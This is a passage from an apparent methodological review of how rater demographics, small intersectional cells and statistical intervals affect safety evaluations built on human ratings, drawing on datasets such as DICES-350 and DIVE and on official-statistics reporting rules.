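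Their results for the group association index differ from those for DICES-350. Three groups remained significant after correction: Black raters as a whole at 1.12, Black raters aged 28 to 43 at 1.29, and Black raters aged 18 to 27 at 1.38. Black raters aged 44 and over had an index of 1.06, which was not significant. None of the six combinations of gender and age was significant, even before correction. Age alone made almost no difference, but crossing it with ethnicity gave the largest values in the study. Prabhakaran and colleagues could not test that combination in DICES-350.

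The components of the index show that the two younger cells differ from Black raters as a whole:

| | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same ratings, explains the pattern. Black raters of all ages agreed little with other ethnic groups, which alone raised their index slightly. Younger Black raters also agreed with one another. (The 2025 paper mixes up "high" and "low" when it explains this result.) Agreement among all Black raters was lower than in either of the younger cells, which suggests that Black raters of different ages did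 not agree with one another much more than they agreed with everyone else. A single score for Black raters would average over age groups that judged the images differently.

Rastogi and colleagues write that groups defined by all three attributes were more cohesive than those defined by one. This claim is less well supported, because their tables of the index cross only two attributes at a time. A cell defined by ethnicity and age has about 42 raters, compared with about 21 when it is also divided by gender. Each of the 30 three-attribute cells has enough raters for some kind of score, but the tables do not show how cohesive each cell is.

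The choice of score may also have made the differences between groups look smaller. The index uses the higher of each rater's two answers. This was usually the answer about harm to others, on which the groups differed less.

To see how much the differences would matter in practice, the team repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and compared the average scores. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 as harmful that panels of the remaining raters would probably have passed. The effect is modest, at 5% or 6% of images chosen for being contentious.

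### Different cells stand out in different datasets

DICES-350 and DIVE both cross gender with ethnicity and use the same index, so their cells can be set side by side. Bold type marks values that passed the permutation test before correction:

| | DICES-350 (conversations) | DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | **1.26** | 1.02 |
| White women | **0.75** | **1.14** |
| Black men | 0.83 | 1.07 |
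| Black women | **1.13** | **1.12** |
| Latinx men | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Latinx women | **1.20** | 1.03 |
| Asian men | 1.02 | East Asian 0.91, South Asian 1.02 |
| Asian women | **0.54** | East Asian **1.05**, South Asian **1.15** |

Black women are the only group with nearly the same result in DICES-350 and DIVE. White women agreed with one another less than with outsiders when rating conversations (DICES-350), but more when rating images (DIVE). White men's DICES-350 value is the only one in the table that remained significant after correction, and their DIVE value was unremarkable.

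The two datasets differ in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible for the differing results. DICES-350 has three possible verdicts, while DIVE has a five-point scale, and Rastogi and colleagues noticed that some groups prefer the extremes of that scale and others the middle. The group labels don't match either, because DIVE's East Asian group includes people from the Middle East and its South Asian group includes people from Southeast Asia. The DICES-350 cells in the table have between 7 and 16 raters, while those in DIVE have more than 60, so some of the striking values in the DICES-350 column are probably noise.

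The group that rates more severely can also differ between datasets. In DIVE, trained raters rated as safe many images that the diverse pool considered unsafe, while in DICES the experts called more conversations unsafe than the crowd did. Published results can therefore suggest which attributes to record and cross, but the evaluator has to measure again which cells are sensitive for each new task.

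The two analyses of DICES seem to disagree about the effect of ethnicity on its own. Homan and colleagues write that ethnicity had an effect only in combination with another factor, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that ethnicity was the only attribute with a significant result by itself. The findings differ partly because one analysis measured how strict raters were and the other measured how much raters in a group agreed with one another. Latinx raters could agree with one another unusually often without being any stricter than other raters. The data also differ, since one analysis includes raters in India and the other covers only the 104 raters in DICES-350.

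The regression coefficient labelled "Black" is easy to misread. Because the model contains interactions, this coefficient (−0.19) compares only Black men with White men in the first phase of collection. For men in the third phase, which is the DICES-350 data, the interaction with phase adds 0.53, so the difference becomes +0.34. To learn about ethnicity alone, an evaluator should average the model's predictions over genders, ages and phases instead of relying on this coefficient.

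### The objection that groups explain little of the disagreement

Some researchers doubt that demographic groups deserve this much attention, because most disagreement is between individuals, including individuals in the same cell. Alipour and colleagues' result for gender and ethnicity is some evidence for this, as is the small gain from crossing attributes in Homan and colleagues' model. DIVE raters' comments also suggest many other reasons for disagreeing. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read 5,372 of these comments and found raters reacting to distorted faces, to images that did not match the prompt, and to the wording of the task. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red paint. Some raters thought it looked like blood, while others pointed out that the prompt specified paint, a disagreement with no obvious link to age, gender or ethnicity.

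Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, take the objection further and argue that some polarization cannot be attributed to any group at all. They measure polarization by the shape of the histogram of ratings, from 0 for a single peak to 1 for separate peaks of equal height. For each item, they search through possible groups of three or more raters, whether or not the members have anything in common. If even the least polarized group's ratings have more than one peak, they call the remaining polarization inherent. They often found it in two datasets of online comments, but never in DICES.

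This result probably has more to do with the number of raters than with demographics. The two comment datasets have about five raters per comment. Suppose five people answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale. Every group of three or more then has separate peaks, so no grouping can explain the disagreement. DICES has about 70 or more raters per conversation and only three possible answers, so at least three raters must have given the same answer. A group made up of those three has no polarization, so the search was bound to succeed in DICES whether or not the raters' attributes mattered. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also suggest that low rater counts are one cause, and estimate that about 20 raters per item are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis.

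They also compared the polarization within real groups to that within random groups of the same size. Ethnicity was significant in three of the four datasets and gender in two, but most of the values were small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the significant values for DICES-350 were −0.043 for Black raters and 0.066 for Asian raters. The signs are hard to interpret because the formula gives positive values to groups that are more divided internally than random ones, while the accompanying explanation treats such groups as having negative values. The tests take one attribute at a time, so they provide no evidence about intersectional cells.

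A better reply to the objection is that an average over all items can hide the influence of group membership. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, studied about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults and found that the attribute dividing the audience changes from image to image. One image may divide people by party and another by gender, while a third hardly divides them. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos similarly warn that opposite splits on two comments can cancel out when an analyst pools them. A single figure for the whole dataset is then low even if group membership strongly affects the ratings of some items. The conversation about the lynching tree, which sharply divided Black and White raters, is one such item.

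Prediction studies offer some further support for crossing attributes. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that sends each rating through different parts of a network depending on the rater's demographics. The model did especially well on datasets with a lot of disagreement. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that finer-grained attributes explain raters' views better than single attributes, and their method of combining attributes with the text outperformed simply joining the two. This evidence for crossing is only indirect, because a more flexible network can predict better for other reasons.

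The objection also confuses two tasks, predicting one person's verdict and estimating a group's average. Take the invented safety filter again and divide its raters into two equal groups with miss rates of 0.14 and 0.18. Raters within each group have a standard deviation of 0.10. Each group is 0.02 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.02² = 0.0004, compared with 0.10² = 0.01 within them. Group membership explains

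0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.01) = 3.8%

of the variation in raters' miss rates. It explains only about 0.3% of the variation in single verdicts, since these vary from reply to reply as well. Those are the kind of numbers that critics cite. But the average member of the second group still finds four more unsafe replies in every hundred, and a company that serves both groups would want to know that.

The objection does hold against using a group's score to guess what a particular member thinks. In this example, if miss rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rater from the more lenient group would have a higher miss rate than a randomly chosen rater from the stricter one about 39% of the time. When people within a cell differ this much, the score of a cell with nine raters also depends heavily on which nine people the evaluator happened to recruit.

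## Counting the raters in each cell and measuring the uncertainty

A cell's raw score depends on which of its members the evaluator happened to recruit, so the evaluator should begin by counting them. In DICES-350, a cell often has only three or four raters. Collecting many ratings from each of them does not make up for this, because a strict rater tends to be strict about every reply.

### How raters spread over the cells

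Each new attribute multiplies the number of cells but only adds to the number of single-attribute groups. Like DIVE, DICES-350 has 10 groups and 30 cells. Its 104 raters average 52 per gender, 35 per generation and 21 per ethnic category, but only 3.5 per cell. A fourth attribute with four values, such as education, would add just four groups but raise the number of cells to 120, so at least 16 would be empty.

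The real cells are uneven as well as small. Prabhakaran and colleagues list these counts for pairs of attributes:

| | Women | Men | Millennials (either gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Black | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Latinx | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Multiracial | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| White | 16 | 9 | 2 |

Two ethnicity-by-age cells have only two raters each. If an evaluator also divides them by gender, each resulting cell has zero, one or two raters.

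*DICES Dataset* describes a plan to recruit 120 raters, ten in each of 12 cells made by crossing three generations with four ethnic categories. But 16 of the 123 people recruited were multiracial, a category the plan did not include. The quality filter then removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and six Black raters but no Latinx raters. Counts made before filtering can therefore be very inaccurate for particular cells.

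Published counts can also be wrong. Prabhakaran and colleagues' table adds up to 42 raters from Generation X or older, whereas *DICES Dataset* reports 27. The higher figure is impossible, because only 31 people of that age took part even before filtering. The two papers agree on 28 Millennials, so the cells with two raters are probably right, but the released data is a better source for the other age counts.

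Cells can stay small even in a much bigger pool. D3 has about forty times as many raters as DICES-350, yet only 41 of them gave a gender other than man or woman. Spread over eight regions, they form cells of between 1 and 11 people. If attributes are unrelated, a cell's expected share of the pool is the product of the shares of each attribute. Suppose women are half of a pool, the youngest band a fifth and one ethnic minority a tenth. Young women from that minority would then make up 1% of the pool. A pool of 100 would contain one of them on average, and none 37% of the time. DIVE has no empty cells because Rastogi and colleagues recruited for each cell separately and got about 21 raters in each.

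### Missing answers and several identities

A rater who leaves a demographic question blank drops out of every cell that uses it, though she still counts towards her other single-attribute groups. Homan and colleagues made their demographic survey optional, so 44 of their raters have no recorded ethnicity. Even low non-response rates add up across questions. If 5% of raters skip each of three questions, independently, 14% are missing from the three-way table.

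An evaluator can keep raters who did not state an attribute by adding "not stated" as a value of each attribute, but this increases the number of cells from 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 to 3 × 4 × 6 = 72. Dropping these raters is simpler, and it is harmless if they rate like everyone else. But people who would rather not state their ethnicity may well judge a reply about ethnicity differently. The evaluator can easily check for a difference by comparing these raters' average miss rate with everyone else's.

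Raters with more than one ethnic identity are also hard to assign to a cell. DICES-350 puts all 13 of them in one multiracial category, so a woman who is both Black and Asian counts towards neither group, and her cell includes people who may share neither identity. Each combination could have its own category, but five ethnic categories allow 31 combinations. A third option is to count each person in every group she names. If each of the 13 named two, the sizes of the ethnic groups would add up to 117 instead of 104. The groups would be larger, but some would share raters, so the usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference, which assumes separate people, would no longer apply.

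### Why raters are the sample

Take ten raters from one cell of the running example, each of whom judges all 100 replies. They produce 1,000 ratings, and suppose their raw cell score is 0.16. The textbook standard error for a share is

√(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000) = 0.012.

This would be correct if every rating came from a different person. But the evaluator wants to know how people in this cell judge the replies, and has asked only ten of them. In the extreme case where every rater flags everything or passes everything, a hundred verdicts from one person contain no more information than a single verdict.

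A better formula separates the sources of variation. For *n* raters who all judge the same *m* replies, the variance of the raw cell score is

*σ*<sub>r</sub>²/*n* + *σ*<sub>t</sub>²/*m* + *σ*<sub>e</sub>²/(*nm*).

Here *σ*<sub>r</sub>² is the variance between raters, some of whom are stricter than others, and *σ*<sub>t</sub>² is the variance between replies, some of which are worse than others. *σ*<sub>e</sub>² is the remaining variance, which is particular to one rater and one reply, such as when a joke offends only one rater. Only the last term shrinks with the total number of ratings.

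In the running example, raters' miss rates over the 100 replies have a standard deviation of 0.10 within a cell. That figure already combines the first and last terms, so if the score is meant to describe only these 100 replies, its standard error is

0.10 / √10 = 0.032,

which is 2.7 times the naive figure. To reach the same precision with independent ratings, an evaluator would need 0.16 × 0.84 / 0.032², or about 134 of them. The 1,000 ratings are worth no more than that.

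The middle term also matters if the score is meant to describe all the replies the filter would let through. Suppose the share of raters who flag a reply has a standard deviation of 0.20 across replies. The standard error then rises to √(0.001 + 0.04/100) = 0.037. This extra uncertainty largely cancels when the evaluator compares two cells that rated the same replies, because an unusually bad batch raises both scores.

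Under the same assumptions, having the ten raters judge 200 replies instead of 100 would lower the 0.032 only to 0.031, while having twenty raters judge the original 100 would lower it to 0.022. DICES-350 contains more ratings than DIVE (36,400 versus 31,980), but DIVE's come from six times as many people, so its cell scores are much more reliable.

Even the correct standard error measures only how much scores would vary across different samples of people recruited in the same way. All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, had at least a technical or community-college education and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. If people who refuse such studies are more easily upset, the scores are too low in every cell, and the confidence intervals don't account for that bias.

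### What changes when real evaluations keep track of raters

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much this matters on real ratings. They resampled existing datasets to simulate two models, one that matched human raters and one with a fixed share of its verdicts randomly altered, and examined how many ratings were needed to tell the two apart. One resampling method drew a new set of raters for every item. The other sampled raters and kept each person's verdicts together across items.

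Keeping the same raters across items made the evidence look weaker. In DICES-350, with 30% of verdicts altered and 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for accuracy was 0.019 when each item had its own raters and 0.045 when the raters were kept the same. With 20% altered, the result was significant at 25,000 ratings when each item had its own raters, but not even at 50,000 when the raters were kept the same. In a dataset of social-media comments where the same people had rated batches of 20, keeping the batches intact raised the number of ratings needed to reach significance on accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

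*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggested that using as many as 100 raters per item could make experiments more sensitive, but Pandita and colleagues point out that this and similar studies treated a person's ratings of different items as unrelated.

Pandita and colleagues compare models and leave demographic groups to future work, so their figures do not carry over directly to a cell's score. Their resampling method would also make a small cell's score look more certain than it is. They draw up to 100 raters with replacement, even in a test where the original data had been cut to five people. Those 100 draws repeat each person about 20 times and add no information about what a sixth person would say. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that such oversampling is a poor substitute for more raters. An evaluator who drew 40 raters from a cell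 of four would cut the apparent standard error by a factor of about three without learning anything new. The number of draws should equal the number of raters in the cell.

### Intervals from a handful of raters

Suppose a cell has four raters, a raw score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10 between its raters. The standard error is 0.10 / √4 = 0.05. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, would run from 0.20 to 0.40. The multiplier 1.96 assumes that the evaluator knows the true standard deviation, but four raters give only a rough estimate of it. If the true value is 0.10, the one calculated from four raters will typically lie between 0.03 and 0.18.

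The *t* interval uses a larger multiplier when there are fewer raters. For four raters the multiplier is 3.18, and the interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. That range includes the overall average of 0.16, so a cell with a raw score nearly twice the average could still be no different from average.

The next table shows both intervals for cells of different sizes. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true score, and it should be 95%. The figures hold if raters' miss rates follow a bell curve and, for the *t* column, if the measured standard deviation is 0.10.

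| Raters in the cell | Standard error | Coverage of the usual interval | *t* interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 70% | ± 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 86% | ± 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 92% | ± 0.07 |
| 24 | 0.020 | 94% | ± 0.04 |

The *t* interval is valid but useless with two raters, because it is wider than the range of possible scores, and it can't be computed with only one.

An evaluator can narrow the interval by assuming that raters vary about equally in every cell and estimating the spread from all the raters together. With 104 raters in 30 occupied cells, the multiplier falls to 1.99 and the interval for the cell of four is again 0.20 to 0.40, which now excludes the average. Whether the cell looks unusual therefore depends on an assumption that data from four raters cannot test. The assumption is somewhat doubtful here, because miss rates can vary more around 0.30 than around 0.16. Reporting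 both intervals would show readers how much the assumption affects the result.

Resampling whole raters, a form of the bootstrap, does not assume that miss rates follow a bell curve. The evaluator draws as many raters as the cell has, with replacement, and averages their miss rates, then repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This works well for large groups and is easy to apply to complicated scores such as Krippendorff's alpha. In small cells the interval is too narrow. The resampled averages vary less than the usual standard error implies, by 2% with 24 raters, 5% with ten and 13% with four. With two raters the interval runs from the lower miss rate to the higher, so it contains the cell's true score only if the two rates fall on opposite sides of it, which happens half the time when the spread is symmetric.

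Bayesian intervals start from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the ratings, and update it with those ratings. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested them against other methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short of 95%. When the questions were independent, a simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval both did well. The Wilson interval uses an adjusted formula for shares and always stays between 0 and 1.

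These simple intervals suit a cell's ratings of a single reply, where each rater gives one rating. If all four multiracial women in DICES-350 called a conversation unsafe, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 51% to 100%. For the conversation about the lynching tree, the Wilson intervals for the share of "unsafe" ratings are 49% to 84% for Black raters and 20% to 55% for White raters. But applying the Wilson formula to 1,000 ratings from ten people repeats the naive mistake of counting ratings instead of raters.

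Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. Among the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every size. An evaluator can use the same model with raters in place of passages. Each rater has a personal miss rate that varies around the cell's true score *θ*, with a standard deviation of

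√(*θ*(1 − *θ*) / (*d* + 1)),

where a large *d* means that raters are much alike.

Their prior for *d* suits passages of text better than raters. It is centered around 1, which for *θ* = 0.16 means a standard deviation of 0.26 between raters. The running example needs a *d* of about 14, but the prior gives values that high a probability of about one in a million. Data from many raters would outweigh the prior, but data from four would not, so the interval would probably be even wider than the *t* interval. A prior based on how much raters varied in the other cells would be much more suitable, though it requires the same assumption as estimating the spread jointly.

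### The size-adaptive test

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test, adapted to group size, of whether the rate of a yes-or-no outcome, such as a favourable decision, differs between a group and everybody else. If there are at least 30 people with each outcome both inside and outside the group, the test uses the usual normal-curve interval for the difference. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian interval with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand. Either way, it reports a difference if the 95% interval excludes zero.

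The exact threshold for switching to the normal-curve interval matters little between 10 and 40. Across many splits of a census dataset, the procedure found 1,097 differences with a threshold of 20, 30 or 40, and 1,098 with a threshold of 10. Lowering the threshold to 1, so that almost every group got the normal-curve interval, raised the count to 1,159. Ferrara and colleagues attribute such extra findings to intervals that are too narrow in small groups.

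One of their census groups had two members, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The normal-curve interval put the group between 19 and 20 percentage points below everyone else, which is absurdly precise for two people, and the bootstrap gave the same result. The Bayesian interval was more sensible, running from 19 points below to 49 points above. But with its flat prior, the pair's estimated rate of high-income predictions was 25%, when the actual rate was zero and everyone else's was about 20%. Priors based on the training data gave intervals less than half as wide. The choice of prior largely determines the result for a group this small, but it made almost no difference for a group of 210.

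Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for the test to detect a difference. If 90% of the population gets an unfavourable decision, a group in which everyone gets one must have at least 35 members before the test can detect a disadvantage. The same calculation applies to raters. If 16% of a large pool flag a certain reply, a cell in which no one flags it must have at least 21 raters before the test can detect that the cell is more lenient than the pool. That is about the size of an average cell in DIVE and far larger than most cells in DICES-350. But the test can detect that a cell is more severe with only two raters, if both flag the reply. When few people flag a reply, the test can therefore detect unusual severity in very small cells, but not unusual leniency.

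The procedure assumes that observations are independent, which is reasonable when each person receives one decision. It fails for miss rates if an evaluator enters every rating separately. The ten raters with 1,000 ratings would supply 160 "unsafe" and 840 "safe" verdicts, both well over the threshold of 30, so the procedure would treat ten people as a large group and give them the narrow interval. The procedure is safe to use on one reply at a time, or on a single yes-or-no fact about each rater, such as whether she flagged more than a fifth of the replies. Using only that fact discards much of the information in her ratings, and for average miss rates the *t* interval is usually better.

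### When cells rated different items

So far every rater in a cell has judged the same replies. In a sparse table, one cell may differ from another only because its raters saw worse replies. Suppose raters in every cell flag 10% of mild replies and 40% of severe ones. If 80% of a cell's ratings are of mild replies and 20% are of severe ones, its miss rate is 0.16. If another cell's ratings are split equally, its miss rate is 0.25. Adding raters would not remove this difference, but it would narrow the intervals and make the difference look better established.

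Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analyse the equivalent problem for models that make predictions about people. They show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups' data differ. Their remedy is to compare a group's score with the score of the whole population, reweighted to have the group's own mix. For a cell of raters, the adjusted difference is

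*cell's raw score − sum over types of (type's share of the cell's ratings × everybody's miss rate on that type)*.

For the second cell this is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0, which is correct because its members judge like everyone else.

When several cells rated the same replies, an evaluator can match more closely by subtracting from each verdict the average verdict of other raters on the same reply. This avoids sorting replies into types, but it cannot use replies that only one cell rated. If an evaluator does use types, the labels should not come from the raters whose verdicts are being compared. A strict rater calls more replies severe, so adjusting for her own labels would remove part of the strictness that the score is meant to measure.

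Because the adjustment uses each cell's own mix of replies, the results for two cells are not always comparable. Suppose raters overall flag 10% of mild replies and 40% of severe ones, while two cells both flag 10% of mild replies and 60% of severe ones. If severe replies are 20% of what one cell saw and half of what the other saw, their adjusted differences are 0.04 and 0.10, even though the cells have identical standards. To rank or compare cells, it is better to calculate every cell's miss rate on each type of reply and average those rates with one common set of weights. A cell that saw few severe replies will then have a very uncertain score, because its few ratings of those replies get much of the weight.

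How much the mix explains varies. In census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that people's other characteristics explained more of the performance differences between ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. A difference that remains after adjustment may be due to the raters or to a feature of the items that the evaluator did not adjust for.

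Every rater in DICES-350 rated every item, so its cells cannot differ in this way. DIVE comes close because of its random assignment, and the raters in an average cell together covered 936 of the 1,000 images. But raters could also press a button to skip an image. If the members of one cell tended to skip the images that disturbed them most, their remaining ratings would make them look more tolerant than they are. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when data are missing in a biased way, both ordinary and adjusted group scores can be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about why the data are missing. Reweighting cannot fix this case, because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. An evaluator can at least count the skipped items in each cell and report that number next to the score.

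## Merging cells, withholding them or reporting single attributes only

An evaluator whose cells are too small for useful scores can merge some of them, leave their scores out of the report, or report scores only for single-attribute groups. These options are easy to carry out and explain, but each can hide a cell where the system scores poorly. The main alternative is shrinkage, which keeps every cell but requires a statistical model.

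### How merging biases a score

Suppose two cells have *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> raters and true miss rates *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *μ*<sub>2</sub>. Their merged score will on average be

(*n*<sub>1</sub>*μ*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*μ*<sub>2</sub>) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>),

which lies closer to the larger cell. Take four younger women with a true miss rate of 0.27 and twelve older women from the same ethnic group with one of 0.15. Merging them gives 0.18 on average, which is 0.09 too low for the younger women and 0.03 too high for the older ones. With a standard deviation of 0.10 between raters, the younger women's raw score would have had a standard error of 0.05 and no bias. The merged score has a standard error of only 0.025, but with the bias included its typical error for the younger women is 0.093, nearly twice that of the raw score. (Typical error here means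 the square root of the average squared error.)

The evaluator could not tell from the merged result that younger and older women differ. The standard deviation between raters rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11, and the *t* interval runs from 0.12 to 0.24, which excludes the younger women's true rate. Repeating the study with a different mix of raters might reveal the problem. With equal numbers of younger and older women, the merged score would be 0.21, although nobody's standards had changed.

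Merging does help when the cells are similar. For both cells, the merged score has a smaller typical error than the raw score if the true difference between them is less than

*σ*√(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>),

where *σ* is the standard deviation between raters within a cell. This is the same as the standard error of the difference between the two raw scores. In the example it is 0.058, and the true difference of 0.12 is about twice that. The evaluator does not know the true difference, though, and a significance test is a poor substitute. When the difference is exactly at the break-even point, a test at the usual 5% level detects it only about 17% of the time. Finding no significant difference between two small cells is therefore weak evidence that merging them is harmless.

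### Catch-all categories and broad labels

Evaluators often merge people because there are few of them, even if they have little else in common. In Homan and colleagues' chatbot ratings, the "Other" ethnic category contains seven raters. One identified as "Other", two preferred not to state their ethnicity, and four were Middle Eastern or North African and joined the category to preserve their anonymity. According to the crossed model, this group was 2.6 times as likely as White raters to give a verdict other than "safe", with a 96% probability that the difference is real.

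That result is hard to act on. The two raters who did not state their ethnicity could be White, and nobody can recruit more people who are "Other" in the same way. Like the model's coefficient for Black raters, the figure also strictly compares only men in the first phase of collection, so it may depend on fewer than seven people. If the four Middle Eastern and North African raters accounted for the difference, it would be useful to recruit more people like them, but there is no way to tell from the merged category whether they did. DIVE doesn't help either, because its East Asian group includes Middle Eastern raters.

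A broad label can hide large differences even when it looks natural and the sample is big. In *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices*, Le, Angell and colleagues (2025) studied 16,810 students in introductory physics courses at 64 American institutions and compared one score for all Asian students with separate estimates for 19 Asian subgroups. At the end of the course, the highest and lowest subgroup averages were 15.4 percentage points apart, and the lowest subgroup finished about where the highest had started. That gap depends on the two most extreme subgroups, so the average error is a better measure of how much merging distorts the scores. The single Asian score was off by an average of 4.0 points across the subgroups, which Le and colleagues equate to four or five weeks of teaching.

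In the running example, a raw score from four raters is also off by 4 points on average. Safety ratings are different from test scores, but if they varied as much within a broad label as these test scores did, a merged score from thousands of raters would be no more accurate for a typical subgroup than a raw score from four of its members. The opposite results for East Asian and South Asian women in the chatbot ratings suggest that ratings can vary at least that much.

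Le and colleagues also cite an earlier study of physics grades that found no racial inequity when it compared underrepresented minorities with everyone else, a group that combined Asian American and White students. Scoring each group separately showed that both Black and Asian American students did worse than White students.

Recording attributes in detail is worthwhile whatever the evaluator reports, because analysts can merge detailed categories later but can't split broad ones. Until 2011, the United States' national school tests, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), put Asian and Pacific Islander students in one category and placed students of several races in an "unclassified" group with those whose race was unknown. The newer data have separate categories, but analysts must merge Asian and Pacific Islander students again to compare with earlier years, according to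 *Student Groups* from the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs the tests.

### Deciding what to merge before seeing the scores

If cells are merged by a rule based only on counts, the scores can't influence which cells are merged. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of this kind that Boelaert and colleagues used in 2025 to compare language models' answers with the World Values Survey. Within each country and survey wave, they divided respondents by sex, age, education, employment and marital status, then merged rare profiles until every cell had at least 20 people. For the question on happiness, this produced 687 cells from 26,981 respondents, an average of 39 each.

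The same rule would do little for most rater pools. With 104 raters, DICES-350 could have at most five groups of 20, compared with its ten single-attribute groups, so merging would lose more detail than reporting each attribute separately. DIVE has about 21 raters per cell and would need little merging. Counts also don't show which neighbouring cell a small cell resembles. An evaluator with four young Latinx women as raters could merge them with older Latinx women, young Latinx men or young women of another ethnicity, and would have to choose using knowledge of the subject or earlier data.

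If the evaluator chooses which cells to merge after seeing the scores, the merged groups can be misleading. Suppose ten cells of four raters all have the same true miss rate, 0.16. Their raw scores will differ by chance, with a standard error of 0.05. If the evaluator merges the five highest cells and the five lowest, the two groups will score about 0.197 and 0.123. Each group has 20 raters, so the usual standard error of the difference is 0.032. The gap is about 2.3 times that, and more often than not it would pass as statistically significant.

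Someone who wants a filter to pass can merge a high-scoring cell with a lower-scoring one. If the cells are equally large and scored 0.30 and 0.10, the merged cell scores 0.20, which may be under the limit. Two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities can produce 416 different tables, even if the evaluator merges only whole categories and, for age, only neighbouring bands.

Choosing the merges from one half of the replies and computing the scores from the other half can still bias the scores, because the same raters judge both halves. A cell that happened to recruit strict people looks strict in both. Splitting the raters instead would solve this but would halve cells that are already too small. Unless there is an earlier study of a similar task, the best protection is to write down the groups, or the rule for forming them, before looking at any ratings. Merges chosen later can still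 be useful for exploring the data, provided the evaluator reports when they were chosen and includes the raw cell scores.

### Minimum sizes in official statistics

Official statistics have long had rules for withholding the scores of small groups. NAEP reports a group only if it contains at least 62 students from at least five sampling areas. According to NCES's *Minimum School and Student Sample Sizes for Reporting Group Results*, 62 students are enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a group that differs from the whole population by half a standard deviation. The calculation is roughly

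2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² = 62.7.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 2 adjusts for NAEP's sampling of students in clusters, which means each student adds less information.

An evaluator who recruits raters individually can leave out the doubling, which lowers the minimum to about 31. In the running example, half a standard deviation is 5 points, so a cell of 31 raters would usually reveal a difference of that size. Thirty such cells would need over 900 people, about 1.5 times as many as DIVE had. If only a difference of 10 points would matter, eight to ten raters per cell would be enough. The minimum depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, so an evaluator should choose that difference first instead of adopting a minimum from elsewhere.

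American health statistics use a more detailed rule. The standards described in *Reliability of Estimates*, from the National Center for Health Statistics, call for withholding a percentage if it comes from fewer than 30 people or if the effective sample size, after adjusting for clustering and weighting, is below 30. They also rule out a percentage if its 95% interval is at least 30 percentage points wide, or if the interval is more than 5 points wide and its width is more than 1.3 times the percentage. A reviewer must check any estimate with fewer than eight degrees of freedom, which for independently recruited raters means fewer than nine people.

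These criteria conflict when applied to an average miss rate. The minimum of 30 people would exclude every cell in DICES-350 and the average cell in DIVE. Yet with a *t* interval, a cell with a score of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.10 between raters needs only seven raters to meet the width criteria and nine to avoid the review. The minimum of 30 suits surveys in which each person gives one yes-or-no answer, but one rater's average over 100 replies is about as precise as 13 such answers, so the width of the interval is the better criterion here. NCHS does not extend its percentage rules to averages, although it suggests that the principles may be relevant. In its reports, it flags an average as unreliable when the standard error is at least 30% of the estimate.

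A flag keeps the number visible, but readers may ignore the flag, and it can be wrong. NAEP used to flag doubtful estimates with an exclamation mark but stopped after research showed that the flag was unreliable.

### Who disappears

Minimum group sizes exclude minorities first, because minorities supply the fewest people. Yavuz and Kaplan (2026), in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, counted the states in which NAEP did not report a group's average. The count was more than 40 in some years for American Indian and Alaska Native students, and between 10 and 15 for Black and Hispanic students. International tests have a lower minimum, which for PISA is 30 students and five schools.

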